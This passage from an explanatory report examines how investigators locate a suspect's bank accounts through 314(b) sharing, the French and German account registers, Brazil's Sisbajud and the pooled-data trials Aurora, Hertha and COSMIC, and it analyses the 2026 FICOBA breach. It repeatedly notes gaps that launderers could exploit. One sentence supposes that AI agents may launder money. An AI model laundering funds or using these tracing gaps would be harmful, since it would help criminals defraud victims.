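| Information unconnected with the recipient's customers | Not addressed | Allowed |

Stipano is probably right about fraud, since the 2020 wording had already made most of that change. The other changes could matter more to someone looking for accounts.

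Real-time sharing lets Bank A warn Bank B while the $20,000 is still in the nurse's account. Sidley's *Beyond AML* points out that fraud depends on delay, and that the funds may have passed through several accounts by the time one bank finishes its internal review. It suggests that banks check whether their approval procedures are fast enough to use the permission.

With the change in the last row of the table, it is now clear that Bank A doesn't need a reason to think that the student, or anyone connected with him, banks with the institution it contacts. It can send the device number to any registered institution, which can add the number to its monitoring software. In principle, this allows something like a nationwide search for a device without using a name, though the search would reach only the institutions that had registered and chose to look.

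The bank regulators have backed the change. The OCC drew banks' attention to it on July 9 in *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent a similar letter the same day. Taking part is still voluntary, but McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether examiners will expect banks to use 314(b) against fraud. If they do, that expectation may raise participation more than the fact sheet does.

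### How many institutions take part

Over 7,200 institutions were registered in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. That is about 2% of the roughly 335,000 BSA filers, but this figure understates participation among eligible institutions, since many filers are ordinary businesses that report large cash payments and can't register.

A fairer estimate, from the fraud-detection software company BioCatch (2026), is that about 12.3% of eligible institutions participate. The rate is over 40% among banks, credit unions and broker-dealers, but only about 2% among money services businesses, which include the firms that move money fastest.

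Both sides have to register before they can share under the safe harbor, so gaps in membership multiply. If 40% of banks are registered and a payment goes from one randomly chosen bank to another:

chance that both are registered = 40% × 40% = 16%

If the payment goes from a bank to a money services business, the chance that both are registered is 40% × 2%, or 0.8%. These figures give a tiny credit union the same weight as a national bank. Large banks handle far more payments and are probably more likely to register, so the share of payments between registered institutions is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

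Membership has hardly grown in recent years. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* already counted over 7,000 participating institutions at the end of 2019.

Registration also says little about use. In fiscal 2025, over 65,480 SARs mentioned 314(b) in their narratives:

65,480 ÷ 4.8 million SARs = about 1.4%

Just over 1,690 institutions filed those reports, fewer than a quarter of those registered. The number of institutions citing 314(b) in SARs rose by almost half between 2018 and 2020, from 1,033 to 1,523, but has grown by only about 11% since.

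The 1.4% understates how much banks share. FinCEN encourages filers to mention 314(b) but doesn't require it, and an exchange of information that clears a customer may not lead to a SAR. Still, regular sharing appears to be uncommon. *FinCEN's Updated 314(b) Guidance* (Taylor, 2026) cites the Federal Reserve's 2026 survey of risk officers, in which 23% of institutions had not enrolled and fewer than one in five shared information regularly. The survey's 77% enrolment rate is far above BioCatch's estimate for banks, so the surveyed institutions were probably larger or more active than average.

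### How fast banks answer

Answering a 314(b) request is voluntary, and the rule sets no deadline for responses. FinCEN's annual review doesn't report how long responses take.

The best available evidence on response times is thin. Datos Insights reports that some institutions take weeks or months to respond, which often makes the information useless. Its research can't show how common such delays are, because it drew on interviews with software vendors and a survey of 19 executives in the United States and Canada, according to a summary of the full report by LaPorte. *FinCEN Just Made 314(b) a Fraud-Fighting Tool* (Sattler, 2026) also describes late replies as a common failing. Sattler works for a company that sells software for handling the requests, as does Taylor, so both have a reason to stress how slow the manual method is.

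Taylor describes the manual method as one analyst sending one email to one counterparty. This could take an hour between two analysts who know each other, or a month if the email goes to a shared inbox at a bank with a backlog. Some institutions use shared platforms instead, and Verafin's *Information Sharing* puts the company's own network at more than 2,500 institutions.

A late reply can leave an account out of the first SAR. Suppose Bank B answers the analyst the next day and Bank C takes 40 days. If Bank A detected the activity on the day it wrote to them, it generally has to file by day 30. Its SAR will show where the $28,000 went, but not that the same device opened the cleaning company's account. An investigator reading it on day 31 would have only a single payment to connect the company with the student.

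Banks have several reasons to hesitate. Over half the executives in the Datos research cited concerns about privacy and data security. Others saw little value in taking part, had too few staff, or worked under inconsistent policies on what they could share. Large banks readily share information with each other, but are more reluctant to share with small banks and non-bank firms, whose safeguards they trust less. A criminal who spreads money among small institutions might be harder to trace, because fewer of those institutions may be registered and those that are may get fewer answers.

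Banks also have little incentive to answer requests. The bank that asks may stop a loss or complete a SAR, while the bank that answers does unpaid work and may find that it has to file a SAR of its own. BioCatch argues that clearer guidance won't change this, and that regulators should give banks credit for sharing during examinations. This seems more promising than further encouragement, which FinCEN has offered since at least 2020 with little effect on registration. But examiners would have to reward useful answers rather than the number of messages, or banks might send each other many requests of little value.

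### Asking a bank abroad

If Bank C tells the analyst that the cleaning company has already sent its $28,000 to a bank in Singapore, Section 314(b) will seldom help the analyst trace the money further. A foreign institution can take part only if it has registered and the BSA requires it to run an anti-money-laundering programme, which rules out most banks that operate only abroad.

A US bank may still ask, without the safe harbor. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025), issued on September 5 that year, explains that the BSA generally doesn't prohibit sharing information with foreign banks. The facts behind a SAR are open to sharing, including:

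- payments, with their amounts, dates, account numbers and counterparties;
- the names of account holders and beneficial owners;
- alerts from monitoring software;
- internet addresses, locations and device numbers.

The foreign bank might guess from these facts that a SAR exists, which FinCEN accepts provided nobody confirms it. The US bank also may not reveal that it has not filed a SAR. If banks could say so whenever it was true, a bank's silence would suggest that it had filed one.

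The guidance deals only with the BSA. A bank still has to consider US privacy laws, state law and the law of the other country, and the safe harbor would not protect it if a customer objected and sued. The June 2026 fact sheet also restricts passing information along. Bank C may send its own branch or affiliate in Singapore what it learned from Bank A under 314(b), but only for the purposes the rule permits. The safe harbor covers the transfer only if the recipient itself qualifies as a financial institution under the rule.

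A direct question could still be much quicker than an exchange between FIUs, because Bank C already knows the receiving bank and the account number, as a victim's bank does in a recall. If the Singapore bank replies that the same device controls two other accounts there, Bank C can include them in a SAR. FinCEN would then have the link to Singapore it needs to send a request to that country's FIU. But Singapore's secrecy rules may prevent the bank from replying, and FinCEN's guidance doesn't require it to reply, just as it doesn't require banks in the United States to.

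## Central registers of bank accounts in Europe and elsewhere

EU law requires every member state to have a central account register, a state database or single query system that shows which institutions hold accounts for a given person. A French detective can use one to find out where a suspect banks without asking a bank. France stores the whole list in one place, while Germany leaves the lists with the banks and lets officials search them all at once.

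### France's stored list

The French tax authority, the DGFiP, has kept a national file of bank accounts called FICOBA since 1971 and computerized it in 1982. By 2021 it held about 800 million account references, 300 million of them for active accounts, according to *Avis du projet FICOBA 3* (2021), an opinion from DINUM, the state's IT directorate.

When someone opens an account in France, the bank sends the DGFiP a notice with the bank's name and address, the holder's identity, the account's number and type, and the date. It sends another if the account changes or closes. According to Service-Public.fr's official guide, *Bank Account File (Ficoba)* (2023), the entry stays in FICOBA for the life of the account and 10 years afterwards. The file covers current, savings and securities accounts and safe-deposit boxes, but it doesn't record balances or payments.

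Banks sent more than 128 million notices in 2020, about 350,000 a day. Boursorama's *Question bancaire (épisode 12)* describes the updates as automatic and continuous. They may not be instant, since one aim of the redesign that DINUM reviewed was to shorten banks' filing times.

Tax officials, judicial police officers, certain judges, bailiffs, notaries settling an estate and some family benefits staff can consult FICOBA. Professional secrecy covers the entries, and parliament must pass a specific law before anyone else may see them, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

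France can match a batch of names to bank accounts overnight. Each evening the central bank sends the DGFiP the names added that day to its central cheque file, which covers people banned from writing cheques. The DGFiP checks them against FICOBA and returns the details of their cheque accounts the next morning, according to Banque de France (2023). A detective with online access should get a single answer faster. By comparison, a 314(a) search can take 28 days and normally returns only the names of institutions.

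Even with a stored list, slow access can delay a search. During the 2002 to 2007 parliament, the MP Gorges complained in *huissiers* that staff handled bailiffs' queries by hand and often answered late, which gave debtors time to put their money out of reach.

### Germany's search of the banks' own files

Germany introduced its system after the September 11 attacks, and the law took effect on April 1, 2003, according to *Anzahl und Entwicklung von Kontoabfragen durch Sozialbehörden*, by the members of parliament Springer, Witt and colleagues. Each bank must keep an up-to-date file of its accounts that BaFin, the financial regulator, can search automatically.

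Police looking for a suspect's accounts send BaFin a form. BaFin searches the banks' files for the name and sends the police the results. No bank employee has to do anything, and the law requires technical safeguards that stop the banks from seeing whom BaFin looked up.

According to BaFin's *Account information access system*, the files must include the account number, the dates of opening and closure, and the names and birth dates of holders and authorised users. They also include the name and address of any beneficial owner who isn't the holder. If a man runs his mother's account under a power of attorney, a search for his name should find the account. France was slower to record authorised users and beneficial owners. DINUM noted in 2021 that the DGFiP was already adding them to the existing version of FICOBA.

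BaFin handled 142,011 requests from law enforcement in 2018, up from 137,409 in 2014, according to a letter from the regulator published by FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information platform. Other authorities go through the Federal Central Tax Office, which carried out 915,257 searches in 2019 and 1.14 million in 2021, according to Basic Tutorials, a technology website.

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
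| Where the data are | One file at the tax authority | A file at each bank |
| Updates | Notices from banks, continuously | Each bank keeps its own file current |
| Authorised users | Being added in 2021 | Included |
| How an answer arrives | Overnight for bulk matching | By automated search, after a form to BaFin |
| Yearly use | 41 million consultations (2020) | 142,011 police requests (2018); 1.14 million searches by the tax office (2021) |

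The French figure probably includes bulk matching for taxes and cheques, so it doesn't show that French police search for accounts more often than German police do. The counts also don't show how long German police wait for an answer. Software does the search, so it should be quick, and most of the delay presumably comes from preparing and processing the form.

### From national systems to a European link

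The EU's 2018 anti-money laundering directive (Directive 2018/843) made registers compulsory and gave member states until September 10, 2020 to set them up. It accepts either design. A register must cover safe-deposit boxes and all payment and bank accounts with an international bank account number (IBAN), and must identify the holder, anyone acting for the holder and the beneficial owner. National FIUs get immediate access. A 2019 directive extended direct access to designated police and asset recovery authorities in serious crime cases.

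Some countries were late. Ireland, for example, didn't adopt the regulations for its register until 2022.

The 2024 package extends the registers to securities accounts, crypto-asset accounts and virtual IBANs, which are extra account numbers that route payments to another account. Member states generally have until July 10, 2027 to put the new directive into national law. Germany's law and France's FICOBA already covered securities accounts, so adding them will change less in those two countries than elsewhere.

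The European Commission must link the national registers by July 10, 2029. An FIU or designated police authority could then search all of them with one query. Until then, an investigator looking for someone's accounts across the EU has to approach each country separately. A companion directive, 2024/1654, gives the police access to the link and requires banks to supply transaction records in a standard electronic format. The standard format should save time when investigators combine statements from several banks.

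American investigators won't be able to query the link themselves. FinCEN will still have to ask a European FIU, which can search its own country's register and find accounts that no bank has ever reported. Once the new rules apply, the FIU will have five working days to reply.

### What a register still misses

Suppose the man in Ohio with 10 accounts lived in France and held all of them there. Six are in his own name, including one at a small lender and one he opened last week. His company has two, and his cousins hold the other two for him.

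A search of FICOBA for his name should find all six of his own accounts, or 60% of the total, once FICOBA has received the bank's notice about the newest one. If the company's bank has recorded him as its beneficial owner and FICOBA includes that detail, the search finds eight, or 80%. The 314(a) search in the earlier example found 40% of the accounts when the request named only him and 60% when it also named the company. These numbers are invented, but the difference reflects real advantages of a register, which covers small institutions as well as large ones and keeps adding new accounts.

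Neither system would find the cousins' accounts by searching for his name, unless the cousins had formally given him authority over them.

A stolen identity causes a similar problem. A reply published by the Assemblée nationale advises victims of identity theft to consult FICOBA to check whether someone has committed fraud in their name. An account the thief opened will be listed under the victim's name, so the victim can find it, but a detective who searches the register for the thief won't.

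Some entries are wrong or out of date. A customer who finds a mistake in FICOBA must ask the bank to correct it, because the DGFiP relies on what the bank sends. The redesign that DINUM reviewed would check the entries against national records of people and companies. This should improve name matching, but it can't show that the person named on an account is the person who uses it.

A larger gap is geographic. FICOBA lists accounts opened in France, so if a man in Paris uses his phone to open an account at a Lithuanian bank, that account belongs in Lithuania's register, and the French police may have no reason to ask Lithuania. The European link should close this gap within the EU, but not for a bank in Dubai. Adding crypto-asset accounts to the registers won't cover self-hosted wallets either, in which people hold crypto-assets with their own keys and no institution identifies them.

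Even a complete register helps only the agencies that connect to it. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that criminals diverted €157 million through bank identity fraud in France in 2020, 10 times as much as in 2016. Only €4 million of this came from welfare payments, but the national audit court urged the government to finish an automatic exchange between the welfare agencies and FICOBA, which the court had requested before.

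There is little evidence on how much the registers achieve. The German government told parliament that it didn't know what successes its searches had led to, according to Basic Tutorials. The tax office passes the results to the authority that asked for them and isn't told the outcome. So the case for registers rests mainly on how they work. It is strong on speed, since an overnight match is clearly faster than a fortnightly mailing, but nobody has published the share of a criminal's accounts that a register finds.

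### Searching and freezing in one step

A register normally helps only with the first of an investigator's three tasks, finding the accounts. In Germany, however, if a search uncovers accounts of suspected terrorists who live in the EU, BaFin may freeze those accounts itself, according to BaFin's *Electronic Account Retrieval System*.

Brazil uses one system to find accounts, freeze them and obtain their records in ordinary court cases. A judge enters a person's tax number and an amount in Sisbajud, a platform that the National Council of Justice launched in 2020 to replace an older one. The platform sends the order to banks, brokers and payment companies. Each freezes what it holds for that person, up to the amount, and reports back, normally within about two working days. The judge can also use the platform to request account statements and the contracts the person signed when opening the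 accounts.

Since 2021 a judge has been able to set an order to repeat automatically for up to 30 days, to catch money that arrives after the first attempt. A single search can miss that money because the account may be empty that day.

Because each order includes a tax number, banks seldom have to choose between customers with the same name. But Sisbajud freezes only accounts under that number, so it does not freeze money in a cousin's account.

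Freezing accounts this quickly can tie up more money than the account holder owes. Each institution acts without knowing what the others have frozen, so a man who owes 10,000 reais and has that much at each of three banks can temporarily lose the use of 30,000. The judge must then release the excess. The target also learns from a freeze that someone is after the money, so a register is better for detectives who want to watch an account quietly.

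### The FICOBA theft

From January 28 to February 13, 2026, an intruder searched FICOBA with a civil servant's stolen login. The civil servant worked outside the DGFiP and had access because ministries exchange information. The finance ministry described the case in April in *Fuite de données personnelles du fichier FICOBA*, in reply to a question from the MP Sitzenstuhl (2026), and said the intruder hadn't exploited a software flaw.

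The searches exposed the details of up to 1.2 million accounts out of more than 300 million, according to The Record's *Attackers breach France's national bank account database*. The details included account numbers, names, addresses and some tax numbers. Over 17 days, that is an average of up to about 70,000 accounts a day. Few officials could have a legitimate reason to look up that many, so a daily limit on each login would probably have stopped most of the theft.

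DGFiP's *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires FICOBA* (2026), a set of answers for the public, makes the defenders' case that the risk was often limited and that people had no need to change banks. The intruder saw less than 1% of the bank details in the file, and no balances, payments or passwords. Someone with a stolen account number can try to take money by direct debit, but first has to register with a bank as a collector of such payments and forge the customer's authorisation.

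The lawyer Wery (2026), in *Vol des données FICOBA*, calls the theft a catastrophe and a concrete fraud risk. Wery and the DGFiP seem to differ more in tone than in substance, because the DGFiP also warned of fraudulent messages and of callers posing as bank advisers. A caller who knows someone's name, address, bank and account number would sound much more convincing than one who has only a phone number.

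The theft would have been worse if FICOBA had held account balances, because the thief could have picked out the richest victims. In 2021 DINUM had refused to approve a plan to add balances and, eventually, transactions, after finding no adequate legal basis and no sign that parliament had debated the change.

The response also affected legitimate users. The DGFiP cut off outside access as soon as it detected the intrusion and had not restored it when the ministry replied on April 28, more than ten weeks later. Police officers may have had other ways to get answers, but they had presumably lost the fastest one. A central register can stop working for everyone at once, whereas when 314(a) software fails at one bank, the other banks still answer.

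The theft doesn't appear to have been the last at the tax authority. In September 2026 the MP Bloch asked the government about later intrusions into other DGFiP systems, which had exposed data on several hundred thousand people and businesses (*Graves failles de sécurité des systèmes d'information de la DGFiP*, 2026). He also asked what the DGFiP had changed since the FICOBA case.

Germany's design keeps each bank's account records in a separate file, so a thief who breaks into one file gets only that bank's customer data. The design offers less protection against a stolen login, the method used in France. Someone with a stolen login to the central search system might be able to query every bank, and the banks wouldn't notice because the law requires searches to be hidden from them.

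### The privacy objection

Even if nobody breaks into it, a register records the accounts of an entire population, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. People can't opt out of FICOBA. Critics also worry that governments will find new uses for a register once it exists, as happened in Germany. Germany introduced its system to fight terrorism and money laundering. According to *Entwicklung des Kontenabrufverfahrens*, a parliamentary question from the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, tax and welfare offices gained access in 2005 and bailiffs in 2013, and searches over debts of less than €500 became possible in 2016. Tax offices, welfare offices and bailiffs now make most of the searches. If the police made about as many requests in 2019 as in 2018, they accounted for roughly one in seven searches in 2019.

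The parliamentary group that asked the question considers the searches an important tool against tax fraud, welfare fraud and terrorism. Germany's Constitutional Court confirmed in 2007 that the searches serve important public interests, according to a government reply published by the Bundestag (2012). The court also found that the law hadn't defined clearly enough which welfare authorities could use them.

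A register can give a person under investigation more privacy than a 314(a) request. A detective can use it to find out where the suspect banks without any bank learning that he is a suspect, whereas a 314(a) request tells thousands of banks. The drawback is that a register records a little about everyone, not just the few people under suspicion. The German design seems the best compromise, provided someone checks the log of searches.

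### Why the United States has no register

Congress has been reluctant to make banks report who their customers are. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that banks report the total yearly flows into and out of most accounts to the IRS. Banks and many members of Congress objected that this would invade customers' privacy. The administration raised the threshold from $600 to $10,000, but the plan still failed. A register would reveal less about each person, since it need not include amounts, but it would probably meet the same opposition.

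The obstacle to a central register in the United States isn't mainly technical, since government agencies there already collect account data from banks. A 1996 welfare law requires states to compare the names of parents who owe child support with bank customers every quarter, so that they can seize money from matching accounts. Banks also report interest of $10 or more a year to the IRS, along with the customer's taxpayer number. These reports form a partial list of accounts, but tax secrecy law limits who may see it, and accounts that pay no interest don't appear.

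Cost is a weak objection too. The French redesign had a budget of €14.4 million over three years. FinCEN estimated that federal 314(a) requests cost $637 million in 2024 alone, though that estimate is disputed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the French one leaves out what banks spend on their notices. But French banks send their notices once for all users, while American institutions must search again for every new list of names.

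### The company ownership register that lost its companies

The United States did build a register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them, and reporting began in January 2024. The register didn't list bank accounts, but it could have supplied names for an account search. If the man in Ohio had reported owning three companies, an agency could have found all three under his name and included them in a 314(a) request.

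In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which are almost all of the companies the law covered, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but they don't have to name owners who are US persons. So a search of the register for an American who conceals their ownership through an American company will usually find nothing, unless the company reported before the exemption.

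Even with full reporting, investigators might not have found everyone, because companies reported their own owners and a launderer could have named a relative or failed to file. But some people who hide money are careless about their paperwork, and a false report would have given prosecutors another offence to charge.

Without the register, an agency has to look for a suspect's companies in state records, tax files, SARs and the statements of accounts it already knows about. State records are often little help because many states don't ask who owns a company. The company's bank usually knows, but the agency has to find that bank first, and a 314(a) search for the owner's name may miss it.

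European countries have kept their ownership registers. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to the general public, but the police and FIUs still have access. They can look up a suspect's companies in the ownership register and then search for each company in the account register. Because the account registers must also record beneficial owners, a search for the suspect's name may find a company's account even if investigators didn't know about the company.

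## Trials of pooled bank data, from 2019

An account register can show investigators where a suspect banks, but not which other people's accounts he uses. Investigators might find those accounts by tracing payments between them and his own, but a single bank sees only the payments its own customers make and receive. In 2019 five Dutch banks began planning to examine their payments together, and central banks and regulators have since tested the same idea.

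### Five accounts at five banks

Suppose a thief tricks someone into sending $50,000 to an account at Bank A. Within an hour the money moves to an account at Bank B, and then to others at Banks C, D and E. Each account holder keeps $500 and passes on the rest.

Four payments link the five accounts. Banks A and E each see one payment, and banks B, C and D each see two. Bank C knows only that its customer received $49,000 from one person and paid $48,500 to another, which could happen if the customer buys and sells cars.

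Network analysis treats each account as a point and each payment as a line between two points. With all five banks' payments, software can draw the whole chain and detect that nearly the same sum crossed five banks in an hour, shrinking by $500 each time. Ordinary payments form chains too, as when one person's wages become another's rent and then a mortgage payment, so the software also checks how fast the money moves, the amounts, and how many people each account deals with.

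Pooled data could save investigators a lot of time. Without it, an investigator who starts with the account at Bank A needs that bank's records to learn about the account at Bank B, then Bank B's records to learn about Bank C, and so on. If each bank takes 30 days to produce its records, reaching the last account takes:

4 sets of records × 30 days = 120 days

With pooled data, a single search could show all five accounts. The investigator would still have to work out who controls them, because the holders might be five mules who have never met the thief. The search would also miss any account that never exchanges money with an account in the chain.

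### A simulation with 29 banks in six countries

With real payments, nobody knows how many launderers the software has missed. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, avoided this problem by using simulated payments in *Project Aurora* (2023). The simulation covered two months of transactions among 155,250 people and businesses, who banked with 29 institutions in six countries. The team first mapped who would normally pay whom, then generated payments from the map and checked them against real statistics.

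The team then planted two types of laundering. In the first, money spreads from one account through layers of others and comes together again at the end, with mules taking a small cut at each step. In the second, launderers split cash into deposits below the reporting threshold and pass the money on.

The team compared three views of the data: each institution's own payments, all payments in one country, and all payments in the six countries together. It measured success mainly by the share of planted launderers that the software flagged. This measures completeness across all the launderers in the data rather than across the accounts of one target.

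Fixed rules like those many banks use found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone. The best method was a graph neural network, which learns from both the structure of the payment network and each account's behaviour. It found about 80% of the launderers when it used data from all six countries.

That comparison changes both the software and the data at once. According to the report, machine learning found more than twice as many launderers as the rules, apparently even within a single institution. If so, better software raised the share of launderers found from 25% to over 50%, and pooling added less than 30 percentage points more, so banks could get a large part of the improvement without sharing data.

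Most of the models trained on labelled examples of laundering also raised fewer false alarms than the rules did. The reduction was about 40% when institutions worked alone and about 75% with a national view of pooled data.

The simulation made the software's task easier in several ways. Every institution recorded complete data in the same format, no laundering scheme lasted longer than 14 days, and criminals didn't change their methods. A real launderer who knew that banks were looking for fast chains could leave the money in each account for a month. The simulated crypto exchanges were more realistic, since the software had data on the money going in but very little on what came out.

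### Moving the analysis instead of the data

Pooling everyone's payments in one place creates the same privacy problem as a central register, and payments reveal far more than a list of accounts. The Aurora team therefore tested three ways to protect customers:

- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.
- **Local differential privacy** adds random noise to the data before a bank shares it, which makes it harder to connect a payment with a particular person.
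- **Federated learning** leaves the data at each bank. The bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own customers and sends only the changes in the model to a central server, which combines them with the changes from other banks.

The team first tried to encrypt everything, but the encrypted data were too large to process, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. It then encrypted only the personal details, including account identifiers, and added noise to the payment data. The table compares the results with those of fixed rules at institutions working alone:

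| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | – |
| Protected data pooled in each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Protected data pooled across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools that train a model together | 70% | Over 75% |
| All data stay at each institution | Just under 70% | 40% |

Protecting the data seems to have reduced detection only slightly, since the cross-border pool still found about 75% of launderers, compared with 80% without protection. The figure in the last row is less certain. The report's summary says this arrangement found twice as many launderers as the rules did, which would be about 50%.

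The last arrangement is the least useful for tracing accounts. Each bank gets better at recognising its own mules, but nobody can connect the payments at Bank A with those at Bank E. National pools have the same weakness when money crosses a border. If Bank D is in another country, investigators can follow the chain only as far as the payment that leaves their own.

None of the methods makes customers fully anonymous. Someone with the key can decrypt the personal details, and an attacker might reconstruct some of a bank's data from the changes it sends to a shared model. Investigators also need a lawful way to identify people, because a flagged account is useless to them until they know whose it is.

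Even large improvements would leave many false alarms. BIS Innovation Hub cites estimates that 90% to 95% of banks' alerts are false. Suppose the banks' rules produce 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are correct and 950 are false. If the best protected arrangement tripled the correct alerts and removed 80% of the false ones, the banks would have 150 correct alerts and 190 false ones:

precision = 150 ÷ (150 + 190) = about 44%

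This would be far better than 5%, but more than half of the alerts would still concern innocent customers.

### What a payment system can add

The system that carries payments between banks already holds a pool of data, so banks can get a wider view without building a new one. *Project Hertha*, a 2025 study by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, tested how much the operator of such a system could help.

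The team used AI models trained on anonymised bank data to simulate a year of retail payments in a country modelled on the United Kingdom. The simulated data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. About 1% of the accounts took part in 2,000 planted laundering schemes of 10 types.

In the experiment, each bank could see everything about its own customers, including their cash and card transactions. The operator could see only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with codes in place of the sender's and receiver's names. It gave each account a risk score and passed the score to the account's bank, which combined it with its own information. The experiment trained the models on seven of the ten types of scheme and used the other three to test how well they recognised unfamiliar types.

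| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar schemes | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New schemes | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator's scores raised the overall share of illicit accounts found from 44% to 49%. The software flagged 1% of accounts in each test, so it couldn't find more launderers simply by raising more alerts. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are illicit, and the banks flag 1,000. On their own, the banks find 440 illicit accounts and wrongly flag 560 others. With the operator's scores, they find 490 and wrongly flag 510, about 9% fewer false alarms.

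The average combines very different results for different schemes. The operator helped most when a scheme used many accounts at several banks, and for some schemes its scores doubled the accuracy of detection. It helped much less with schemes that involved few accounts or mixed bank transfers with cash.

An operator can also choose how many accounts to flag. When the simulated operator flagged only the riskiest 0.2% of accounts, 5% of its alerts were false. By flagging more, it could find up to 51% of the illicit accounts, but then 73% of its alerts were false. An investigator with one suspect might accept the longer list and check each account against other evidence, while a bank deciding whether to block payments would probably prefer the shorter one.

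All these results depend on confirmed cases from which the software can learn. When the team gave it no past examples and told it to look for anything unusual, the operator's detection rate fell from 39% to 6%, and 92% to 95% of alerts were false. If AI agents launder money in ways people don't, there will be few confirmed cases at first, so the results for new schemes are probably the better guide. With the operator's help, a more advanced model improved the banks' result for new schemes from 0.15 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines completeness with precision.

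### Why the two simulations disagree

Aurora's main comparison shows detection rising from 25% to 80%, while Hertha's shows a rise from 44% to 49%. Much of the difference arises because Aurora used simple rules as the baseline for that comparison, while Hertha compared the operator with banks that already used good software and knew a lot about their customers.

The projects also pooled different data. Aurora's cross-border software could examine every payment in six countries, and many of the laundering schemes planted in its data crossed borders. Hertha's operator saw one payment system in one country. Its simulation had no business accounts, so it couldn't show how well the method would find a company that a launderer had set up.

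Hertha seems the better guide to what pooling would add at a well-run bank. Aurora is closer to the best case, because it starts with poor monitoring and ends with very wide sharing. Some real banks do monitor poorly, and an operator could, in principle, have examined the domestic transfers that TD Bank left unmonitored.

Neither simulation measured how many of one person's accounts the software found. Both counted illicit accounts or launderers across the whole data set, so the software could score well by finding a few accounts in each of many schemes. Aurora's diagrams of the networks it detected come closer to what an investigator needs, and the diagram for the cross-border pool showed the most connections.

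The BIS Innovation Hub has been trying to move *Project Aurora* on to real data. According to its project page, in July 2025 the Hub asked organisations for examples of privacy technology in use against financial crime, and it planned a series of real-world tests that could lead to a pilot.

### Why the Dutch banks stopped

Five Dutch banks, including ABN AMRO, ING and Rabobank, founded a joint company called Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in 2020. It searched their combined payments for patterns that no single bank could see.

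The banks began winding TMNL down in 2024, after the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that allows banks to share information mainly about higher-risk customers. TMNL's method also needed data on ordinary customers' payments.

The restriction protects people whom nobody suspects, but it removes much of the benefit of pooling. In the example, Bank C's customer may appear to be low-risk because he has a salary, a clean record and only one odd payment. If Bank C can't share his payments for that reason, the other banks can't see that his account connects theirs. TMNL closed because of the law, so its closure is little evidence of whether the method worked.

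### Singapore's COSMIC

On April 1, 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, a platform that lets banks share customer information with each other. MAS developed it with six large commercial banks. MAS (2024) says a bank may share a customer's information on it only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows certain defined warning signs.

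Suppose a new trading company receives payments far larger than its stated business would explain. If there are enough warning signs, its bank can ask another participant for information about the company. As Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* explains, a bank can also send information without being asked or put a customer on a shared watchlist. Sharing is voluntary for now, as it is between American banks under section 314(b).

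According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, COSMIC covers three risks: the misuse of companies and other legal persons, the misuse of trade finance, and payments that help the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Companies are a sensible priority, since FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) found that information on who owns them was largely unverified beyond the checks that banks and other regulated firms make on their own customers.

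Fintech News Singapore reports that information shared on the platform led banks to file additional suspicion reports and close a "significant number" of accounts, and helped the authorities identify suspicious networks. The article gives no counts, and even counts wouldn't show how many suspicious accounts the banks had missed.

COSMIC deals with real criminals rather than simulated ones, but it tests a different method from Aurora's. Banks use COSMIC to ask about a customer who has already raised suspicion, while Aurora's software searched everyone's payments for patterns. If none of the five account holders in the example showed enough warning signs, the banks couldn't share anything about them, and COSMIC wouldn't reveal the chain. It also can't help with accounts outside its six member banks.

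That second gap should shrink, because MAS plans to add more banks and more types of risk to COSMIC within two years. FATF's evaluators recommended expanding COSMIC, as reported in Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. MAS also has to limit what FATF calls de-risking, in which banks drop customers who seem not worth the trouble of keeping.

### Starting from known scam accounts

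Another Singaporean scheme, the National Scams List, is closer to an investigator's search. The police are building it to share data with banks and other companies. In trials, participating banks used the list to find and disrupt scam accounts that nobody had reported, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The government has proposed a law to extend this kind of sharing to crypto firms, online platforms and phone companies.

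The police don't say how many unreported accounts the banks found, and the published figures are about money. In the first half of 2026, victims lost about S$410.6 million to scams, 17.9% less than a year earlier, and the police froze more than S$97.7 million, equal to about 24% of the losses. The list may have contributed to the fall in losses, but Singapore also capped the number of SIM cards per person and restricted some new crypto registrations in the same six months.

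Cryptocurrency seems harder to recover than ordinary money. Victims lost about S$65.5 million of it, and the police froze crypto worth just over S$8 million, or about 12%, compared with about 26% for ordinary money. The categories don't match exactly, since a thief can turn stolen bank money into crypto before the police reach it. But the gap is consistent with money becoming harder to follow once it leaves the banks, as it did in Aurora's simulation.

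In May 2026 Singapore announced a trial that is more like Aurora. MAS (2026) is pooling data from five banks to train models that identify risky accounts and transactions, with help from the police and the government's technology agency. Scams suit such a test because victims often complain later, which would reveal some accounts the models missed. A trial on the proceeds of bribery or drug dealing would rarely have that check.

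## What accounts AI agents can hold and use, 2025 and 2026

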